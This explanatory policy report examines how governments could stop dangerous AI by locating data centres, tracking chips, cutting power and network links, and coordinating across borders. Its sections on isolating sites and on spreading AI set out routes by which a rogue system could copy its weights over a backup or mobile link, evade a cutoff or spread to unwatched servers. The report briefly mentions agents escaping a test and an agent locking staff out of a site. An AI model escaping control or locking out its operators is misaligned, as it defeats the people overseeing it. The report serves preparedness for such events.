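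After the Virginia events, regulators are also writing rules to stop data centres from disconnecting from the grid too readily. PJM expects national requirements in 2027 for how large a disturbance data centres must tolerate. Texas has had its own requirements since August 2026, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that sites that disconnect during minor disturbances could be ordered off the grid. These rules won't prevent a deliberate shutdown, because a data centre can't draw grid power through an open breaker. They may make a shutdown safer, because other sites would be less likely to disconnect when the first one is cut off.

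## Finding the machines and cutting their network links

To close a data centre, officials need to know where it is and who runs it. Unless they are willing to stop everything inside, they also need to know which machines the dangerous system is using. The location and owner of a giant site like Colossus 2 are public knowledge, but few outsiders know what its accelerators are doing on a given day. A smaller cluster may be hard to find.

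### How concentrated AI computing is

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China. The European Union has less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

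Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Google alone holds about a quarter. The US government could therefore reach the owners of most of the world's AI computing power by contacting five American companies, though some of their machines are abroad.

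Individual sites hold much smaller shares. These are the five largest that Epoch AI tracks:

| Site | Owner | Computing equipment (MW) | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

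Together the five sites have 4,419 MW of computing equipment, 28% of the total at the 99 sites in the database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the AI computing in use worldwide on December 3, 2026. If computing power is roughly proportional to electrical capacity, the five sites hold about 13% of the world total (0.28 × 0.46), and Colossus 2 alone holds nearly 4%. The coverage estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so the five sites' share could be from 8% to 22%.

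Computing can be missing from the database without being hidden, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and has studied the United States more closely than other countries. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary cloud data centres, whose owners could give a government the addresses. China is harder to assess from outside. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems.

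Any list also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If growth is steady, the total ever sold doubles at the same rate, so a list that was complete in March would miss about half of the world's AI computing power by December.

### Finding a site from outside

Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's researchers knew from news reports which Mississippi county Amazon was building in, but not the exact site. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found a large patch, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

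Researchers can also estimate a site's size by counting its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. The method fails if they misidentify the equipment. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

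Some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. A standard AWS data centre, for example, has no visible fans but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power. Epoch AI's searches also tend to miss sites under 100 MW. Yet with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, a 100 MW site could have the computing power of almost 120,000 H100s, enough to train a powerful model.

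Thermal images can show whether a building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that a data centre's chips run and need cooling around the clock, so the building may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Drones can take more detailed thermal images once someone has identified a building to check. Ordinary satellite images sometimes show that a building is in use too, because spinning fans appear with coloured smears. Epoch AI saw these smears on some of the cooling fans of one building at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, which was part of why it concluded that the building was operating. But neither kind of image is likely to show whether the computers inside are running AI.

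Permit and utility records can give governments information about data centres that satellites can't. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often includes the owner's name, the address and blueprints. The local utility knows how much electricity each customer uses. Permits are most useful for planned sites, because officials can learn of a data centre before construction begins. They are less useful where developers can build without them, and a permit for a colocation building may not mention its tenants.

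Electricity records can reveal a cluster inside an ordinary-looking building, but they depend on the utility's cooperation and may miss a site that generates its own power. Small clusters are also harder to distinguish from other users of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is about what one rack of advanced GPUs draws. Both ranges are probably too low because they leave out many data centres that companies run for themselves. An investigator with only electricity bills would have thousands of buildings to check, plus the factories and cold stores that use as much power.

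Intelligence agencies can also look for noise, vibrations from compressors and fans, and electromagnetic signals from computers. These signals are especially helpful for finding underground sites, but *How to Catch a GPU* describes them as a way to confirm a suspicion, because investigators must already know roughly where to look. Some people have suggested that a state could hide clusters under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build undersea clusters large enough to train leading models.

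The sizes in the next table are rough judgements based on these sources.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Most sites with large generators, often before construction | Unpermitted sites, tenants, changes of plan |
| Grid records | Sites above about 10 MW; smaller ones if there is another clue | On-site power; AI that looks like other industry |
| Satellite images | Most sites above 100 MW; smaller ones if the approximate location is known | Buildings without visible cooling; what the computers do |
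| Thermal images | Whether a suspected building is running | Small clusters in buildings that are warm anyway |
| Chip sales records | In principle, any purchase, however small | Smuggled and resold chips |
| Location checks on chips | In principle, a single chip | Older chips, and any chip whose owner has defeated the check |

A hidden site has to escape all of these methods at once. A developer who puts a 50 MW cluster in an old factory might keep it from standing out in satellite images, but would still need a large electricity supply and tens of thousands of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres contain many other specialised components, so their suppliers' records could also help expose hidden sites. On-site inspections could then settle most doubts, if inspectors had building plans to check for hidden rooms.

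### Tracking the chips

Only a few companies design advanced accelerators, so their sales records should be the best starting point for a register. Tracing the chips becomes less reliable after the first sale, because chip makers often deliver to a company that assembles servers, which sells the servers to a cloud company or a reseller. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a cluster can take weeks or months after delivery to begin operating.

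Smuggling to China despite US export controls shows how much the records can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling investigators detect, and the researchers considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

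The known cases are large. US prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia equipment to a front company that sent servers on to China. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation. Trade statistics show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

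The 660,000 smuggled H100s were about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, so they have a limited effect on a global halt. But a government looking for one dangerous system needs to find a particular cluster, and the owners of smuggled chips have already tried to hide them.

A location check would show roughly where a chip is after it has changed hands. One version uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer in less than 38 milliseconds.

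The owner can delay a chip's answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the answer arrive faster than light allows. The weak point is that someone could extract the chip's key, put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer in its place, and move the chip to Shanghai. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such protocols relatively straightforward but warns that current chips probably aren't secure enough to resist tampering. Checks based on satellite navigation are also vulnerable because people can fake GPS signals. A chip that stops answering is suspicious too, but it could already have been moved anywhere.

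### Working out who is using a machine

The company using an accelerator often doesn't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Deals for particular sites are often secret. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A halt to all large-scale AI computing would also stop other uses, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media.

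Cloud companies can tell which customer is renting a machine, although the name on the account may be a shell company's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how Chinese users use computing power unless it requires identity checks like those banks carry out. Such checks would be particularly useful in AI emergencies because officials could quickly find customer names that only cloud companies have now.

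In an emergency, officials may have to trace an attack back to the building that houses the machines. The victim's logs contain the internet address the attack came from. Public registries show which network the address belongs to, and that network's operator can look up the customer and the machine. If the machine is only a relay that an AI agent has broken into, investigators have to examine its logs for the previous address and start again. With several relays in different countries, each step may require another company's help or another court order.

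Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing rogue AI systems this way but warn that it could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". They are most optimistic if the system has spread to only a few data centres. If it is running on many personal computers or hacked machines, an accurate register of large sites would hardly help.

### What a halt would require

In a 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt, list 35 measures that governments could use to stop dangerous AI work. They rate 15 as highly ready, meaning that no technical obstacle prevents their use. Another 12 need significant effort, and 8 have no working prototypes.

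| Group | Examples | Highly ready | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres, location checks | 3 of 5 | Sellers' records and export licences, but no international register |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new factories, controlling equipment, closing factories | 2 of 5 | Export controls on advanced chipmaking machines |
| Monitoring of computing | Computing thresholds, limits at data centres, controls built into chips | 2 of 8 | Thresholds in EU and Californian law, but no routine government monitoring of sites |
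| Monitoring of developers | Reporting, outside tests, whistleblowers, espionage | 4 of 7 | Reporting duties and some government testing |
| Limiting the spread of models | Protecting weights, restricting access, limiting open release | 2 of 6 | Companies' own security and access rules; many open-weight models |
| Research | Tracking key researchers, banning certain work | 2 of 4 | Little beyond companies' own policies |

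A measure can have a high rating even if it doesn't exist yet. Governments could start inspecting data centres with today's technology, but they would need legal authority, trained inspectors and, for sites abroad, another country's consent. Most of the low ratings are for controls inside the chips, such as secure location tracking and hardware that enforces limits on use. These are the measures that would let officials rely less on the owner's honesty, but they would take years to introduce because new chips have to be designed and old ones replaced.

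Some data-centre controls are simpler. Officials could limit how fast accelerators exchange data with each other, which would make large training runs impractical but leave enough capacity to serve many models. Barnett and colleagues also include a switch to turn off a site's chips. Both controls would have to be in place before an emergency, and somebody would have to check that the operator hadn't bypassed them.

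Controlling chip factories works much more slowly. Production of advanced AI chips depends on a few dozen factories, which are expensive, fragile and easy to observe, so rival states could use satellite images and electricity use to check that they had closed. Closing them would stop the number of accelerators from growing but would not switch off existing ones. Since that number may double in nine months, closing the factories first would leave far fewer machines to find later. But they would have to close before anyone could be sure that the next generation of chips was dangerous.

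*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls the technical, legal and institutional preparations for a halt an "Off Switch". It does not specify which computing a government would need to monitor once the halt began. A government that monitored sites above 10 MW might have about a thousand to watch. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would raise the number to tens of thousands, many of which do no AI work.

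### Isolating a site from the network

Once officials have found the right building, they can try to cut its network links. A large data centre usually has fibre-optic cables from several carriers, which enter at different points so that one digging accident can't cut them all. In a colocation building, the carriers' cables end in a shared room, where technicians connect them to the tenants' equipment. In the hypothetical Ohio building, staff could unplug one customer's cables in that room within minutes. If the staff refused, each carrier could switch off its end of the line.

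Large cloud companies also run private fibre between their sites. Some of it is "dark fibre", cable that a company rents and connects to its own equipment. The cable's owner can't turn off that equipment remotely, so it may have to send someone to disconnect the fibre by hand. Officials therefore need a list of cables as well as internet providers.

Many networks also swap traffic directly at internet exchange points, shared facilities in major cities. An exchange can disable a data centre's connection without affecting anyone else's. But traffic would soon reroute through one of the site's carriers, so this only works if the carriers disconnect the site too. Closing the whole exchange would disrupt hundreds of other networks and still might not isolate the site.

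Missing a single link can be enough to defeat the whole effort. Data centres often keep a separate connection for emergencies, perhaps through a mobile network, so that engineers can repair the main one remotely. A satellite dish on the roof or a phone near a window would also provide a connection. An AI agent needs very little bandwidth to send instructions to machines outside. Copying a model takes longer. A one-terabyte file of weights needs about 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, and 44 hours at 50 megabits per second, a speed that a good mobile connection can manage.

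Officials would need to disable the site's physical connections or filter traffic in both directions. Withdrawing the site's routes, as Egypt's providers did in 2011, would not be enough, because a program could still send a file out without waiting for replies.

Checking that a cluster has been cut off is difficult because tests from outside can show that the known links are down but can't rule out an unknown one. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* notes that devices for monitoring a cluster's traffic must likewise intercept all or almost all of it to be effective. The paper considers long-term monitoring, in which an operator who cheats loses if inspectors catch them once. In an emergency, evading the cutoff once is enough, because investigators can't undo a successful copy of the weights, even if they discover it the next morning.

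Cutting the network links also doesn't stop the computing. In a single-site training run, the accelerators exchange results over the building's internal network, and the data and checkpoints are usually stored nearby. The run can continue for days unless it depends on something outside, such as a login service in another region or a second building that shares the work. A model that was answering the public would receive no new questions, but an AI agent could keep working on a task with the files and machines it could still reach.

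Cutting a site's network links may also stop the operator's engineers from switching off its machines remotely. If the operator cooperates, officials should first stop the scheduler from restarting jobs, then shut down the model, and then disconnect the site. If the weights might already be leaving the building, they should disconnect the site first and send engineers to finish the shutdown there. Operators could also program their machines to stop after an hour without contact. Cutting the links would then stop the computing too, unless someone had tampered with the program, but an ordinary cable fault could interrupt an expensive training run.

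## Whether spreading AI across clouds makes it hard to stop

Cutting off one building stops an AI model only if no copies are running elsewhere, and most widely used models run in many buildings at once. How hard it is to stop the other copies depends on who controls them. The developer may run the model at many of its own sites, several cloud companies may offer it to their customers, or people outside the developer's control may have the weights.

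| Arrangement | Example | Who has to act | What still runs after the developer obeys an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sites, one operator | Google training a Gemini model in several data centres | The operator | Nothing, if the operator checks every site |
| One model, several clouds | Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | The developer and each cloud company | The service at any cloud company that refuses or is slow |
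| Copies in other hands | Open-weight, licensed or stolen models | Every holder | All the copies that others hold |

### Many sites under one operator

Developers already spread single training runs over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in a group of nearby data-centre buildings and that Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft links its AI data centres with a private network. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, as saying that this network supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth.

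*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the machines and nobody is in charge. People often use the two words interchangeably, which makes it easy to assume that a model spread across twenty buildings cannot be switched off.

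An operator with twenty sites can stop all of them through its shared control plane almost as easily as it can stop one. Spreading AI across sites becomes a serious obstacle if the operator refuses to shut them down. Officials would then have to deal with twenty buildings and perhaps a dozen utilities, and the operator could move work from closed sites to any still running.

### One model on several clouds

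When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, it had to ask Amazon to cut off customers who used the model through Bedrock. Each additional cloud company may be slow to respond, or may want its own legal order before it acts. If a developer and three cloud companies each have an independent 95% chance of complying within six hours, the chance that all four comply in time is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

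Stopping an AI that is spread across clouds is mainly an administrative problem. The big cloud companies are few and well known, and a government could agree on contacts and procedures with them in advance. If the developer has kept the weights secret, these are also the only companies the government would need to contact.

An open-weight model can look much the same to a customer. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reports that Mistral, a French developer, offered its Large 3 model through Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Together AI. But Mistral also published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and share them. Those four companies, and anyone else who had downloaded the weights, could keep serving the model even if Mistral asked them to stop.

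### Copies the developer does not control

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, is among the strongest open-weight models. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model's licence lets anyone run, modify and redistribute it, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot should therefore know who its largest hosts are, and officials could ask for their names. Moonshot has no list of the smaller users and no technical way to stop them.

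A developer can most dependably control an open-weight model before releasing it. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Since the licence permits modification, somebody else could try to train the ability back in.

Kryś and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread a capability on a large scale. Running a single copy takes far less hardware, but to run a big model for many users, a company still needs specialised machines, which usually sit in large clusters and cost more than most people can afford.

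### What fits in one server

Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reports that Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs. If each parameter takes up eight bits:

1 trillion parameters × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits = 1 terabyte

1 terabyte ÷ 8 accelerators = 125 gigabytes per accelerator

A standard AI server holds eight accelerators. AMD's MI355X has 309 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them could hold the model and still have more than half their memory free for calculations. AMD (2026) loaded a much larger open-weight model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, onto one such server. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes because most of them use about four bits each. AMD checked that Kimi K3 worked by giving it 1,319 school maths problems, but made no claims about its speed.

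Older hardware may also be enough. Compressing the trillion parameters to four bits each reduces the file to 500 gigabytes, less than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight 80-gigabyte accelerators. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists a single server of A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, as sufficient for the smaller Large 3 at roughly this level of compression.

A single copy would not necessarily be slow. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot's online service produced 62 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, one conversation would produce 5.4 million tokens a day, or about 4 million words. AMD set up its server to accept up to 64 requests at once, although each would run more slowly when the server was busy.

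The next table compares one server with larger clusters. Its training times assume that Mistral's 3,800 GPUs took 90 days, an invented figure, and that doubling the number of accelerators halves the time.

| Accelerators | Copies of the model | Requests at once | Time to train a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 800,000 | 3.4 days |
| 1,000 | 125 | 8,000 | 11 months |
| 8 | 1 | 64 | 117 years |

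The last entry is too optimistic because training needs several times as much memory as running a model and would not fit on one server. If a government closed the cluster of 100,000 but missed one server of the same kind elsewhere, it would therefore remove 99.99% of the capacity and any realistic prospect of training a successor, but that server could still run the model.

Shutting down all but one copy of a model solves most of the problem if the danger comes from hundreds of thousands of copies working together. But if the model can explain to someone how to make a weapon, a single remaining copy is still dangerous.

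### What closing the largest sites would leave

Closing all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks would still leave an estimated 54% of the world's AI computing running. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025. If the stock has doubled every nine months since, it is now about 37 million, and closing the 99 sites would leave about 20 million. A trillion-parameter model at eight bits per parameter needs 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the remaining machines could in principle hold more than a million copies.

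Nearly all of those machines are busy with other work, and their owners would have to agree to run the model or fail to notice that someone else was running it. Officials could therefore achieve more by contacting owners than by closing buildings. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power could search for the model at all their sites, including the small ones, without disrupting their other customers. But they would struggle to recognise a model that a customer had loaded onto rented machines under another name.

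### Training across distant sites

Training is harder to spread than serving because the machines have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest method, each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of the data. The sites then combine their proposed changes to the weights, update every copy and start the next step.

Training a large model over an ordinary internet connection is not feasible. Epoch AI considers training DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of data would take about eight days, and the training needed around 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years.

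A wealthy company can connect distant sites with dedicated fibre. Epoch AI planned a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of cable. Signals would cross the network in 24 milliseconds. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. But the network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. Such a run would be easy to find, since each site would draw between 300 and 800 megawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they want clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

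Developers can also make the exchanges rarer and smaller. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging results. This cuts the traffic 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse, though the penalty grows with the number of participants. Dividing a run among eight sites is like losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a run at one site.

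Google has since made the method much more resistant to failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can often supply. In simulations with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Under frequent simulated hardware failures, the machines spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 27% for conventional training. Models trained with the two methods scored almost the same on standard tests, 64.1% and 64.4%.

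*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training system in which each group of machines works at its own pace and sends parts of its model to a central program, the "syncer". Once a minimum number of groups have reported, the syncer merges their contributions and leaves out the rest. If one group disappears, the others carry on, and the missing group can catch up when it returns.

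Google designed this system to cope with broken chips, but it would work equally well if a government cut the power to one site. To halt the run from outside, officials would have to close enough sites to bring the number still running below the minimum, or find and shut down the syncer. Without the syncer, the groups would keep computing, but their versions of the model would drift apart. Google could end the run with a single decision because it owns all the sites.

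### Training by volunteers

Two runs in 2026 also let outsiders contribute machines. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Around 20 participants at a time each supplied at least eight Nvidia B200s. They alternated between training separately for 20 minutes and spending about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so the machines were computing 94.5% of the time. At least 70 participants took part during the run. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023.

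In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used mostly consumer graphics cards. They split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages so that each card had to hold only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster.

A government order could still have affected both runs at certain points. Participants in the Covenant run exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, and a program called a validator chose which updates to include. In Agora, a single program run by the company Pluralis admitted new machines. If a government had made Pluralis close it, the run would have shrunk as contributors left. But Avraham and colleagues write that the programs on the contributors' machines are enough for training, and that the company's services only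 make it easier to coordinate and trust strangers. A determined group could probably train a model without those services.

Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, though several companies were aiming to build one. Regulators would have no single point of control to target in such a system, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls a "no off-switch problem". The same paper describes the view of Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, that AI is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general.

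That view underestimates how much scale currently matters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the Covenant model took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model from 2025. Covenant was trained on about 160 accelerators, which would fit in three racks. In March 2025, AI researcher Ege Erdil said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a leading model on ordinary computers was almost impossible, but that it might be possible across several small data centres. Both volunteer runs are consistent with this, since the one using data-centre hardware trained a model eight times the size of the other's.

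The gap could narrow, because Epoch AI found that the computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because organisers would have to persuade people to contribute an enormous number of machines. Folding@home, a protein-simulation project, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak speed, it could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about what training the GPT-4 generation of models took.

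If the largest sites were closed, nobody could train a new leading model for some time, but people could still train weaker models and improve existing ones. One common way to improve a model is reinforcement learning, in which machines spend most of their time working on tasks separately and send back only the results. This suits slow connections, and the company Prime Intellect has already used it to further train a 32-billion-parameter model on hundreds of scattered machines.

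### The smallest site that matters

A threshold that covers every dangerous cluster today will miss some in a few years. Mistral's 3,800 GPUs would fill 53 racks and draw about 7 megawatts with cooling. That is already below the 10 megawatts at which grid records become a reliable way to find a site, although the GPUs may well have been in a larger building.

At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett collected, a developer could train a model as good as Large 4 on a single rack of 72 GPUs within one to four years, or sooner with better chips.

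Lee (2025) calculates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could already repeat the training of GPT-4 about 70 times in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. A site one seventieth as powerful could train it once in the same time.

The hardware needed to run a model is also shrinking. The Decoder reports that a Mistral model with 14 billion parameters scored 85% on AIME, a difficult maths competition for American school students. At eight bits per parameter, its weights take up 14 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card.

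The most advanced models still need the biggest clusters, so a government that controls large sites can delay new dangerous abilities even if it can't contain those that already exist. The delay helps only if people use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a hacking model would exploit.

Developers could also try to disguise a large run by dividing it among several cloud companies, so that each sees an order too small to report. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring." The companies could detect it more easily if they compared customer records and network traffic, but they have few arrangements for doing so.

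### What happened when police seized botnets

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. Police have tried to shut down many botnets, which makes them the closest precedent for stopping software that has spread to other people's machines.

Emotet was among the largest botnets. It infected computers through email attachments, and its operators sold access to other criminals. In January 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of several hundred servers that sent instructions to the infected machines. The machines then contacted police servers, through which police sent an update that removed Emotet in April. Emotet came back ten months after the seizure, when the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version of it on computers they had already infected.

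TrickBot survived a takedown in October 2020. Microsoft obtained a court order and, with partners in several countries, disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, but the operators set up replacements and kept running the botnet.

Some botnets, such as Gameover Zeus, had no central servers, and the infected machines passed instructions to each other. An operation led by the United States broke up Gameover Zeus in 2014 by redirecting the machines to servers under the government's control. This took long preparation, and a new variant appeared the following month. So a decentralised network can sometimes be stopped, but investigators may first have to find a weakness in its design.

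Copies of a large AI model may be harder to disable than a botnet, but far fewer computers can run them. A computer in a botnet usually waits for instructions, so it does little once police have seized the server that sends them. A copy of an AI model contains everything it needs to keep working, so seizing a central server might not affect it. The Emotet botnet could use almost any office computer, and investigators linked it to more than a million, but very few of those could have run a trillion-parameter model. A server that can run one costs several hundred thousand dollars, and its owner would probably notice if something else was using it.

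The returns of Emotet and TrickBot also show why seizing machines may not be enough. Most of the people behind them remained free and could rebuild. Similarly, someone who has kept a banned AI model's weights on a drive only needs to find another server to run it.

### Whether a model could spread before an order arrives

Supporters of shutdown powers can point out that AI still depends on identifiable buildings. An article on Mondaq says that AI systems are "currently nearly all hosted in third-party data centres" and concludes that disconnecting users or closing a data centre will work. But it says models on local devices or a customer's own premises are harder to stop, because this requires remote access and the user may interfere. The conclusion about data centres is well supported for today's commercial services, and the suspension of Fable 5 is a good example.

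Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) warns that, in the worst cases, a rogue system "might be too widely distributed to turn off". One reason it gives is that Claude and ChatGPT already run in multiple data centres, but this is a weak reason because the developers and their cloud partners control those copies. Its other, much stronger reason is that a system trying to avoid a shutdown could copy itself to other servers before people reacted.

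Such a system could probably copy itself faster than officials could respond. Over a fast connection, it could copy a terabyte of weights in less time than Anthropic took to suspend Fable 5, and OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had escaped their test. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a system could access its own weights and find suitable machines that nobody was watching than about speed.

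Colgan and colleagues write that some AI agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. A trillion-parameter model can't, because almost no device has enough memory. The part that moves is more likely to be a small model, or the program that directs the agent and sends requests to a large model elsewhere. If the large model belongs to a developer such as Anthropic, the developer can stop the agent by cancelling its access. If the large model is open-weight, the agent may be able to switch to another host.

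Once a capable system had spread to many independent machines, the remaining options for stopping it would be drastic. In a RAND analysis described by Vox, Michael Vermeer examines three: building another AI to hunt the first, shutting down parts of the internet, and using a nuclear explosion to destroy electronics over a wide area. Each might fail and could do great damage.

Keeping the weights from leaving in the first place would be much easier. Developers can restrict which people and programs may read the file, and limit how fast any data leaves the machines that store it. A strict limit could stretch the time needed to copy a large model from hours to days, but this gives staff time to react only if they are monitoring the traffic. It also does nothing about weights the developer has already published.

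## Stopping AI across borders

A government can cut a data centre's power or send engineers inside only within its own territory. An AI service often involves at least three countries: the host country, where the machines are; the developer's home country; and the countries where people use it. For example, an American developer might run a model in Texas and in an Irish data centre owned by an American cloud company, while British hospitals use the model.

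| Country | What its government can do | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| United States (home) | Order the developer and the cloud company to withdraw the model everywhere | Copies that neither company controls |
| Ireland (host) | Close the building, or cut its power and network links | The machines in Texas |
| Britain (users) | Ban the service and have internet providers block it | Both sites, for everyone else |

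A company's home country has the most power to stop its AI abroad, because it can fine or prosecute the people who control the software. The US letter to Anthropic in June 2026 took two models offline worldwide, and Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that Britain lost access to them without warning. American sanctions and cloud companies' terms of use also allow the US to end foreign access, according to the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge. But these powers only work while the companies still control their machines. If an AI agent had locked their staff out of the Irish site, American officials would need the Irish authorities to shut the site down.

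Britain's export law covers software with both civilian and military uses, which could include AI. According to Mondaq, the law would not directly stop a British company from using such technology in Britain.

Many businesses worry about depending on a switch in another country. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that 74% of respondents to a survey by Proton, which sells alternatives to American online services, feared losing access to their American online services. Two University of Surrey researchers, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, recommend running leading models on machines in Britain as protection against a "foreign kill switch". If the developer could not reach the British copies, an American order would not stop them, and only the British authorities could shut them down in an emergency. A country that protects itself this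 way therefore has more need of its own means of shutting models down.

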